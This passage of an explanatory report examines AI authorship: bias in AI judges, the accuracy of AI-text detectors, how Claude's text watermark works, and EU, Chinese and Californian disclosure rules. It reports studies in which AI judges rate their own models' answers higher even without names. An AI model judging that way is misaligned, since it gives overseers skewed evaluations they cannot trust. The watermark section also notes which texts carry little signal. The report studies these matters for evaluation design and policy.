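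Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, also tested a question of taste, but with newer models that scored one text at a time. He gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four pieces of his own writing and asked for a score out of 10. Only the filename changed, with names such as "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with his own name or no name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude. These shifts are much smaller than the reversals in the Queneau experiment, which fits the explanation that format matters, though the newer models could also explain the difference.

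The average bias can be small even when the bias on particular texts is larger. Gemini scored the files named after Chen and Sergey almost equally overall, but it gave Chen 0.24 points more for an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points less for a section of a popular book. Subtracting the average bias from every score would leave most of these differences in place and could make some scores worse.

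### AI judges that favour their own answers

An AI judge may also compare texts by several models, including its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output too highly. The obvious precaution is to hide the models' names, and a medical study tested whether this works.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

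*D* = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, *D* is 1. Comparing judges of the same answer keeps a good model from looking biased just because it rightly ranks itself first. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers best.

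The average *D* was 1.22 places. *D* was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average is slightly larger than the distance a judge moves its own answer up, because that move also pushes the other answers down. If each judge moves its own answer up by *s* places, the other seven fall by *s*/7 on average, so *D* is *s* + *s*/7. A *D* of 1.22 corresponds to a move of about 1.07 places.

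Hiding the names from the judges didn't prevent self-preference. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15.

The remaining preference may not be a mistake. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it would rate highly, and its standards may be better than those of the other seven. That depends on what doctors would say, and Ansari and colleagues had not yet finished a comparison with doctors' judgements.

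Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured self-preference is real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for judges' uncertainty on hard questions, which can look like favouritism. On one set of maths problems, the correction reduced a Llama model's measured self-preference from 29.4% to 4.4%, though more remained in other models.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models repeatedly choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing prose, then score their own and one another's selections. Because every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, no judge could recognise a writing style. Average self-preference was close to zero after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at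 least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Individual judges still varied considerably, with some biased towards their own selections and others against them.

They then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the evaluator's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. In a second test, on research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style, the effect on overall scores was smaller, at 0.2 points out of 10. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them slightly for feasibility.

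Labels mattered in this study but hardly at all in the medical one, most likely because the medical judges read whole answers. The wording and reasoning of those answers already suited the model that wrote them, so a name added little. A list of story elements has no wording of the model's own, so the label was the only strong sign of who had made it. The phrase "your own" is also clearer than a product name, which a model may not connect with itself.

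Popov found much the same split with 90 texts by current models. When the filename gave no author, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than its general strictness and the texts' general quality would predict. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. Putting the judge's own family name in the filename, instead of a rival's, raised scores by only 0.16 points with Gemini and 0.02 with the other two.

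### Which rule suits which job

An organisation can hide a text's source from evaluators, show it from the start, reveal it only after they have judged the text, or give a false source for some texts. The best choice depends on what the evaluators have to decide.

Hiding the source is best when evaluators are judging quality. Who wrote a summary isn't evidence of how clear it is, and even true labels can turn a lead into a tie. Hiding the source includes removing filenames, author fields and any introductory line such as "Here is the rewritten version", which Haverals and Martin removed from GPT-4's output. Their blind readers took about 26 seconds longer per decision than readers who saw labels, but the extra time may be worthwhile if the labels were being used as a shortcut.

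The choice is harder when the job is checking for errors, because knowing who wrote the text can help a reviewer decide where to look first, such as at references an AI may have invented. But the fallacy experiment gives no reason to think that the words "written by AI" alone make people more careful, and it gives good reason not to tell them that a person wrote the text or took the lead in writing it. A specific instruction, such as "look up every reference", gives the reviewer the useful part of this information and tells them what to do, though these experiments did not test whether it works better than an AI label.

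The person who assigns the checks can know the source even if the reviewer doesn't. Suppose a manager has 100 reports and enough staff to check the references in 40. If 30 of the reports are machine-written and models invent references more often than people do, the manager can send all 30 for checking, along with 10 of the human-written ones. Reviewers get the same instruction for every report and aren't told who wrote it. Because the batch includes human-written reports, reviewers can't infer the source from the instruction, and the manager can see whether people's references are more reliable.

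The person who decides on release eventually needs to know who or what wrote the safety report, because someone has to answer for it and because a machine-written report may still be more likely to contain an error after a check finds none. But if she knows the source from the start, she can't tell how much of her opinion comes from the text. She can avoid this by recording her judgement before she learns the source, then recording any change and the reason for it.

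Suppose an evaluator gives a leaflet on medicines 4.2 out of 5 without knowing who wrote it, then 3.4 after learning that a model did. If she lowered the score because no pharmacist has confirmed the doses, she has found something to fix before release. If she lowered it because the sentences now seem mechanical, she should keep her first score for style. People may stick to a score they have already written down, so a small change after the reveal doesn't prove that the source made no difference to her. She also can't judge the next draft of the same leaflet blind, so someone else has to.

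An organisation can use reversed labels to measure evaluators' bias, but it should not base decisions about the texts, such as whether to release them, on judgements made under false labels. It could give some evaluators true labels and others false ones, and compare their choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as that of Haverals and Martin's human readers, it would need about 200 independent judgements under each labelling. For a bias as large as that of their AI judges, about 30 would be enough. The organisation would have to tell its staff about the deception afterwards, and they might then distrust true labels as well.

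These objections mostly don't apply to AI judges. A judge that starts each task afresh can compare the same pair twice, once with each labelling, and a person can then review the pairs where its choice changed. Removing the labels is simpler where that is possible, but this test takes little work and can be run routinely where it isn't.

Telling evaluators from the start who wrote a text makes sense when a developer is studying one model's habits, because she needs to know which texts the model wrote. It also makes sense when the question is partly about the author, such as whether an apology is sincere.

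### When style gives the source away

Hiding the author's name works well with most readers, who do little better than chance at guessing whether a person or a model wrote a text. It works less well with practised readers. In Russell's study, five frequent users of language models recognised 93% of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written. People who evaluate model output every day may acquire the same skill, so an organisation's most experienced evaluators may be the hardest to keep blind.

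A study can check whether its blinding worked by asking evaluators to guess the source after they have recorded their scores. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. A link between low scores and guesses of "AI" isn't enough to show this, because disliking a text leads some readers to call it machine-written.

Rewriting every text in a uniform style would hide more about who wrote it, but it also changes the text being evaluated. A rewrite may remove clumsy sentences that the evaluator should penalise, or introduce new errors. It is better suited to judging ideas, such as whether a research proposal is novel, than to judging prose.

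Rewriting may not eliminate self-preference in AI judges either. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that leading models could identify their own unlabelled answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced their self-preference, but it returned when the researchers removed differences in style more thoroughly. Mahbub and Feng suggest that judges recognise and prefer their own output at several levels of meaning, so they may respond to the content once the style is gone.

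A better precaution is to choose a judge whose developer made none of the models under comparison. When that isn't possible, Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families and reporting each judge's results separately. A single GPT judge would have moved GPT-5.6 Sol's answers up by nearly three places out of eight, and readers couldn't have detected this from the final ranking. But a mixed panel doesn't remove preferences that all its judges share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.3 places higher, and neither revealing nor hiding who wrote each answer would change that.

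## How a claim about authorship can be checked

The more human and machine writing overlap, the less anyone could learn about a text's author from its wording alone. Schnell gives a formula for the best score any reader or program could reach at telling them apart.

### The best possible accuracy

Schnell imagines two lotteries over all possible essays. In one, an essay's chance of being drawn is the probability that a person would write it, and in the other it is the probability that a model would. A coin flip decides which lottery supplies an essay, and a judge who knows all the probabilities has to say which lottery it came from. Her best policy is to name the one more likely to produce that essay, but she will still be wrong whenever it came from the other.

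How often that happens depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the lotteries. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each essay *x*, ignore the sign, add up all the differences and halve the total:

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x* | human) − *P*(*x* | machine)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the probability distributions of human and machine essays is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no essay could come from both. When half the essays come from each source, the best possible accuracy at identifying the source is (1 + TV)/2, which ranges from 50% to 100%.

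Suppose the judge can see only whether a passage contains an exact date, and that 60% of human passages and 30% of machine passages contain one. The human and machine shares differ by 0.3 both for passages with a date and for passages without one, so the total variation distance is 0.3 and the best possible accuracy is 65%. She reaches that accuracy by answering "human" when she sees a date and "machine" otherwise, which is right for 60% of the human passages and 70% of the machine ones.

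Longer texts help because they contain more clues. If the judge sees ten such passages from the same source, and each is an independent draw, she can reach about 84% accuracy by counting the dates. With thirty passages, she can reach about 96%. Accuracy rises more slowly with real passages, which aren't independent because a writer who likes dates will keep using them. Schnell points out that extra text can never lower the best possible accuracy, but the formula doesn't guarantee that accuracy will reach 100%.

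The formula also works in reverse, so if anyone can reach an accuracy of *A* on an even mix, TV must be at least 2*A* − 1. The readers in Clark's experiment were right about GPT-3 half the time. That gives a minimum of zero, so we can't tell from their results how alike the texts were. On an even mix, Gemini 4 Carbon's results in the test by Desai and colleagues would give an accuracy of about 98.5%, so TV for those texts must be about 0.97 or more, and readers who score near chance are missing differences that exist.

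Wording can reveal which company's model or which person wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 20% of texts from eight other developers. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the author of 55% of about 15,000 conference reviews whose authorship had never been public.

The total variation distance between human and machine writing depends on which writers and which models are compared. Schnell notes that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language produce different distributions of text, as do two versions of a model. A program that separates one group's writing from one model's almost perfectly may do badly on another pair.

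### How often detectors are wrong

A detector is a program that scores how machine-like a text's wording is and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, which was trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and product reviews, and matching passages by each of four models from 2025. The table shows the results with every detector's threshold set at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

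| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little machine-written text only because it flagged nearly everything. Even when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each kind of text, it flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages. A general claim that detectors do or don't work is therefore not much use. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, but it may still flag some human writing. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.15% would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of them.

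Detectors did much worse in an early test. In 2023, as Schnell recounts, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

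Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people who use a small vocabulary in a second language. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, so the detectors flagged fewer essays as machine-written after a machine had revised them.

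Detectors aren't always biased against non-native writers. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from an American graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. In Czech, *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers' essays are less predictable on average than native speakers', so a detector that relied on perplexity would tend to favour the non-native speakers. Jabarian and Imas found low error rates for commercial detectors, but they compared kinds of text, not writers' first languages, so their results don't show that today's detectors are equally fair to native and non-native writers.

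In tests from 2026, the best detectors again rarely flagged human writing, but they missed more machine text than the 2025 figures suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. When a model wrote from a simple request, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. When the model had seen five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

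A detector can fail much more often on text from a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite the abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

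The rewrites that Pangram missed could still be told apart from human abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detector on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and it caught 97.4% of them while flagging about 1% of human abstracts. Pangram evidently hadn't learnt the differences, and the company has since replaced the version they tested. Adding a separate detector for every model isn't a good solution, because the false positives add up. When they ran 23 detectors side by side, 12% of the human abstracts triggered at least one.

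False positives on current writing are harder to measure. Researchers can be confident that a person wrote a text if it predates ChatGPT, but people's writing has changed since then. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classed as human, compared with 0.01% of the older texts. Nobody can check whether the flagged articles were written by a machine, and some may have been.

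Mixed authorship also makes these claims harder to check. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both rarely labeled human-written essays "AI", but that false positives became much more common when "mixed" also counted as AI use. Detectors may also disagree because they define AI editing differently. In one dataset that Desai and colleagues used, a text counts as AI prose once a model has changed about 2% of its words, while Pangram requires more editing.

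### How many accusations are right

The chance that a machine wrote a flagged essay depends on how common machine-written essays are as well as on the detector. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by models. A teacher who relies on her own reading flags 60% of the machine-written essays and 40% of the human ones. If half the essays were machine-written, she would be right 60% of the time, about as often as the readers who judged ten genres.

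Suppose a teacher reads essays from 1,000 students, 100 of whom used a model. If she accuses 60 of the students who used a model and 360 of those who didn't, only 60 of her 420 accusations, or about 14%, are right. If she picked students at random, 10% of her accusations would be right. A detector that flags 99% of machine-written essays and 0.5% of human ones would flag 99 machine-written essays and, on average, 4.5 human ones, so about 96% of its accusations would be right.

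| Who flags the essays | Machine-written essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Accusations that are right | Unflagged essays that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 60 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 14% | 7% |
| The detector | 99 of 100 | 4.5 of 900 | 96% | 0.1% |
| The detector, when few students use models | 9.9 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 67% | 0.01% |
| The detector, with a model it seldom recognises | 20 of 100 | 4.5 of 900 | 82% | 8% |

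In the third row the detector is as good as before, but a third of its accusations are wrong because fewer students submitted machine-written essays. In the fourth row it catches only 20% of the machine-written essays, roughly Pangram's rate with Muse-Glimmer. Most of its accusations are still right, but an unflagged essay has an 8% chance of being machine-written, compared with 10% before anyone ran the detector, so the teacher would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

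The percentage a detector displays is usually not the chance that a machine wrote the text. Schnell explains that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-written. To turn such a score into a probability, a teacher would have to know how common machine-written essays are in her class. Even a correct probability wouldn't show that a student broke a rule, because the rules may allow some help from a model.

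### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a pattern that the developer deliberately adds to a model's text, whereas a detector looks for habits the model happens to have. In Schnell's terms, watermarking changes the machine's lottery so that it overlaps less with the human one. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text to comply with European law, and explained the method in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google already used for Gemini.

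Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how SynthID-Text chooses each token:

1. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token as usual. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", but hardly with "sugary".
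2. The program combines a secret key with the last few tokens (four in Dathathri's experiments) to produce a number called a seed. The same key and tokens always give the same seed, but nobody can predict it without the key.
3. The seed determines several scores for each candidate token. Each score is 0 or 1, and looks random to anyone without the key.
4. The program draws a set of candidates, for example eight, using the model's own probabilities. The same word can appear more than once. The candidates then compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The first score decides the first round, the second score decides the next, and so on, with ties broken at random.
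5. The program writes the winning token and starts again with a new seed.

A program without the watermark would use a random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, the key and the preceding words largely determine the choice, but neither word becomes more common overall, because their scores change with the context. In the standard version, each word's chance of being chosen, averaged over all possible seeds, is the same as without the watermark.

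Readers therefore shouldn't notice a difference, and Dathathri and colleagues found no sign that they did. They compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, and the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) independently tested SynthID-Text on two openly available models. In prose, adding the watermark made no more difference than rerunning the model with different random numbers. In code, it lowered correctness by three points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other.

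To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the seed at each position from the preceding tokens and looks up the scores of the token that follows. The test doesn't require the model or the original prompt. In unmarked text, 0s and 1s should be about equally common, so the scores average about 0.5. In marked text, the average is higher because the selection process favored tokens with 1s.

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph that has eight places where another word would have done as well. In the marked version, seven of the eight words match the ones the key favours, compared with four in ordinary text. If each word has an even chance of matching by luck, an unmarked paragraph would match in seven or more places about 3.5% of the time, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone. In a longer text with 40 such places, the chance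 of 35 or more matching by luck would be less than one in a million.

The person running the test can therefore calculate the false-positive rate in advance, as *TextSeal* (2026) shows for another watermark. With a detector, they have to estimate the rate from trials on human text, which may not resemble the text in question. A watermark test should also be fairer to people who write in a second language, since a small vocabulary doesn't make their writing particularly likely to match a secret key.

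### Why some text carries little signal

Short texts contain few word choices, so luck can explain the matches. Even long factual texts can leave few choices. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica". All eight candidates in the tournament would then be the same word, so the key could not affect which word is chosen. Much computer code has the same problem, and Nemecek and colleagues could detect the watermark in code hardly better than chance. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which weakens the watermark.

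The watermark affects only words that the model chooses, so light editing leaves little signal. If a student writes an essay and asks Claude to correct the grammar, nearly all the words are still the student's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the whole translation is watermarked even though all the ideas came from someone else.

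### What each result proves

A positive result is strong evidence that Claude processed at least part of the text at some point, but it doesn't show that Claude was the author. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and a person may have changed the text since. A student whose essay carries the mark may have had Claude write it, or may have written it in Spanish and had Claude translate it. The mark also doesn't show whether the content is true or any good.

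A negative result proves much less, because the text may be human-written or may come from another company's model, which would use a different key or no watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other possible explanations, such as a passage that is too short, later revision, or a model that didn't yet support marking. A negative result on a long, unrevised essay is some evidence that a particular marked model didn't write it, but it isn't evidence that a person did unless the other models have been ruled out too.

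In November 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) noted that much of Claude's text carried a watermark but that few people could check for it. Anthropic was offering its test only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools.

Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's statement that the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user. The published method stores no such information, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and then identify whose text it was by which key matched. Outsiders could not detect this by testing, so they call for independent audits of how companies manage their keys.

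A school that needs to know how a student produced a particular essay will often learn more from other evidence than from the wording. Schnell suggests draft histories, supervised writing and asking the student to explain or extend the argument. But students can fake drafts, and a nervous student may explain her own essay badly. A student who explains an essay well has shown that she understands the argument, though a model may still have written every sentence.

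## Disclosure rules for text in use

Most readers can't tell from the wording whether a machine wrote a text, and few people can run a watermark test. Lawmakers, publishers and platforms have therefore begun to require the companies that make language models and the people who use them to disclose when text is machine-written. The most detailed rules, in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026.

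### What Article 50 requires

The Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. OpenAI is a provider, and a newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT is a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain these duties with examples. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

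| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Main exceptions for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to an AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark output so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Standard editing, translation, computer code, very short text |
| Label published text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

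The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI covers only direct interaction. A company's chatbot has to identify itself as an AI at the start of a conversation, and calling it an "assistant" isn't enough. An AI agent that handles someone's correspondence must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. But if an employee has a model draft a reply to a customer, then checks the draft and sends it, nobody has to tell the customer that a model drafted it.

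Whether text must be marked depends on how much the model changed it. A summary needs a mark, and so does a rewrite that alters style, structure and meaning, but a grammar correction doesn't. The Commission's guidelines also exempt translations, so Anthropic's watermark, which marks them, goes further than the guidelines require.

Article 50 requires visible labels on much less text. The Commission's examples of text that needs a label include a newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council decision, and a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, on how diets affect a disease. Fantasy novels, private correspondence and most advertisements need no label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything, and the Commission's examples of personal use include students who have AI write their homework. Even if Flanagan's students had been in Europe,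 Article 50 would not have made them disclose how they wrote their apologies.

Most texts in the disclosure experiments, such as poems, stories, thank-you letters and job applications, would therefore not need a visible label. The political arguments that Gallegos and colleagues tested would probably need one if someone published them without review.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

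### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which came out in June. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show regulators in some other way that they comply. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part for providers.

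Under the code, providers must watermark ordinary text of more than 200 tokens, which the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) puts at about 150 words. They may let only verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, test for the watermark, because results for text can be unreliable. By 2 February 2027, providers must make their tests work together so that nobody has to try each company's test separately.

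Ordinary readers therefore depend mainly on the visible label. Deployers who sign the code must show the letters "AI" clearly, for example above the text or near the headline. The European Commission supplies free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified". In tests in several EU countries, people found icons clearer when they included such a word.

### When human review replaces the label

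A newspaper can publish a machine-written article on a matter of public interest without a label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission interprets review strictly. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling, approving the article after a glance or having another AI review it doesn't count. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off, the newspaper loses the exemption.

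The Commission allows the party responsible for a text to be an editorial board or a publishing company, and its contact details can appear in a website's terms and conditions. An AI label that appeared only there would break the rules, because users often don't read the terms.

The code also makes it hard for a regulator to check whether a publisher reviewed a particular article, though it is easy to find out whether the publisher has a review policy. Signatories outside the regulated media must identify who is responsible and describe their procedures and staff, but they don't have to document individual reviews. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft would have required logs naming the human reviewer and the date of approval.

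### Rules in China, California and elsewhere

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require services such as chatbots and writing tools to add a visible label to the text or the interface around it, and a hidden label to the metadata of any file they produce. People who post machine-written text must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find one. If they find neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content.

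The Chinese measures have no general exemption for text that a person has reviewed. A user can ask for output without the visible label but is then responsible for labeling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Copying and pasting text also removes the hidden label, which is stored in the file's data. Platforms then have to rely on the user's honesty or on a detector, which may lead them to label a person's own writing as "suspected".

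California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers images, video and audio but not text. A separate California health care law, in force since 2025, requires clinics to include a disclaimer when they use AI to write to patients about their health, unless a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. Like the EU's exemption, this exception allows review by a competent person to replace disclosure.

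Some platforms use incentives to encourage disclosure. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, report that Medium, a blogging site, limits the distribution and earnings of undisclosed AI-generated writing. AO3, an archive of fan fiction, encourages authors to tag AI-generated work.

Many research venues require authors to disclose AI use but don't specify what to disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Many of these conferences follow the policy of one of four professional societies, none of which specifies the details a disclosure must contain.

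### Why senders may prefer to hide AI use

A sender who discloses AI use pays a cost for certain, while one who hides it pays only if someone finds out. Let *D* be the trust lost by disclosing, *E* the trust lost if someone else reveals the AI use, and *p* the chance of that happening. A sender who cares only about trust does better by hiding whenever

*pE* < *D*

Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed as having used AI lowers trust more than disclosing it does. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. Hiding AI use then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. The chance is probably far lower for a single email, since Zhu and Molnar's readers didn't seem to consider AI until someone mentioned it.

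The calculation is different for a newspaper, which publishes many texts under one name. If each of 20 machine-written articles has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64%. Suppose disclosure lowers lasting trust in the whole paper by the same 10 points, and exposure lowers it by the same 25. Hiding then lowers trust by 16 points on average, so disclosure is the better policy.

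Fines can make disclosure worthwhile even when exposure is rare. Suppose a label costs a publisher €1,000 in lost readers, and exposure would cost it €2,500 in lost readers plus a €50,000 fine. The publisher would lose less by disclosing if the chance of exposure is above about 2%. But a fine only helps if regulators can find and prove violations, and Article 50 sets no fine for personal messages, where machine authorship is easiest to hide.

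People also care about honesty for its own sake. Fang and colleagues described a text written with AI to each of 727 Americans and asked, from either the reader's or the writer's point of view, whether disclosure was necessary. Participants who valued openness more were much more likely to say yes.

Writers saw less need for disclosure than readers did, and the gap seems to be greatest for text that the writer did little to direct, which is also the text readers most want to know about. In the study's baseline case, where the writer had let the AI take the lead, a writer's odds of calling disclosure necessary were 80% lower than a reader's. When the writer had steered the AI towards a specific goal and nothing else changed, the study's estimates imply almost no gap.

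Requiring everyone to disclose doesn't necessarily produce useful information. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 12,577 disclosures in papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, and found that 96.5% mentioned editing the text. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which the 109 researchers they surveyed considered the most important use to disclose. Authors may simply use AI for editing far more often. But 95 submissions contained an identical disclosure, which a detector classed as AI-generated, and shared authorship didn't explain the repetition.

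### What readers infer from a label

Readers may take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean more than it does. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Altay and Gilardi attribute the lower ratings for "AI-generated" headlines to readers' assumption that an AI had written the whole text without human supervision.

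Under Article 50, readers who assume that nobody supervised a labelled text will often be right, because a publisher that properly reviews an article and takes responsibility for it doesn't have to label it. But if a careful publisher voluntarily labels a reviewed article, readers may think nobody checked it, and the publisher loses trust for disclosing more than it had to. Readers may also be wrong about who wrote a labelled article, since a required label can appear on one that a journalist wrote and a model later altered.

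A missing label also does not show that a person wrote the text. Suppose half of the 100 articles on a website are machine-written and the publisher labels 60% of those. Of the 70 unlabelled articles, 20 are machine-written, or 29%. If the publisher labelled 96% of the machine-written articles, two of the 52 unlabelled articles would be machine-written, or about 4%. A missing label is therefore good evidence of human authorship only when nearly everyone complies and few texts are exempt, and Article 50 has broad exemptions.

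People who get used to seeing AI labels may start to assume that unlabeled text was written by a human. That mistake could make them less careful, since labeling text as human-written made readers in Nahar's experiment worse at noticing fallacies. However, the readers in that experiment who saw no labels at all stayed alert.

Labels may also do little to protect readers from manipulation, one of Article 50's stated aims. In Gallegos's study, an AI label made no clear difference to how persuasive political arguments were. Labels can still meet the Act's other aim of informing people, because most readers in the study believed them.

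### Whether some authors pay more

Even a small loss of trust would be unfair if it fell mainly on certain groups of authors. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 1,970 people rate one human-written news article about health. They varied the author's apparent race and gender, and told some readers that AI tools had assisted with the article. This disclosure lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect did not differ significantly between groups of authors.

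The experiment was too small to show that the penalty is equal across groups. The overall penalty was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.021), and detecting a difference between groups takes many more people. If disclosure had carried no penalty for men and twice the average penalty for women, a study of this size would have had roughly an even chance of detecting the difference. Only 53% of participants correctly remembered the author's race and gender and whether the article disclosed AI use, so some may have missed the information that was supposed to affect them.

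Cheong and colleagues did find that disclosing AI use affected authors unevenly when language models rated the article. Without a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated the article higher when its author appeared to be Black rather than Asian, and a Qwen model rated it higher when the author appeared to be a woman. These advantages largely disappeared when the article carried an AI disclosure. Black and female authors therefore lost more by disclosing, but mainly because disclosure removed a preference that was unfair to others. The result may not hold for newer models or other articles.

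Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing the use of AI for translation may also reveal to reviewers that a researcher isn't a native English speaker. They suggest hiding statements about language help until the review is over. The EU's exemption for translation similarly spares non-native speakers a mark on text that expresses their own ideas.

### Whether reviewers can do what the exemption assumes

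The EU's exemption for reviewed text makes sense only if review removes most of the risk that a label would warn about. Experiments give some reason to doubt that it does. Wen's evaluators approved many convincing wrong answers, and a model's suggestions swayed Schroeder's annotators. An editor who starts from a fluent machine draft could make the same mistakes.

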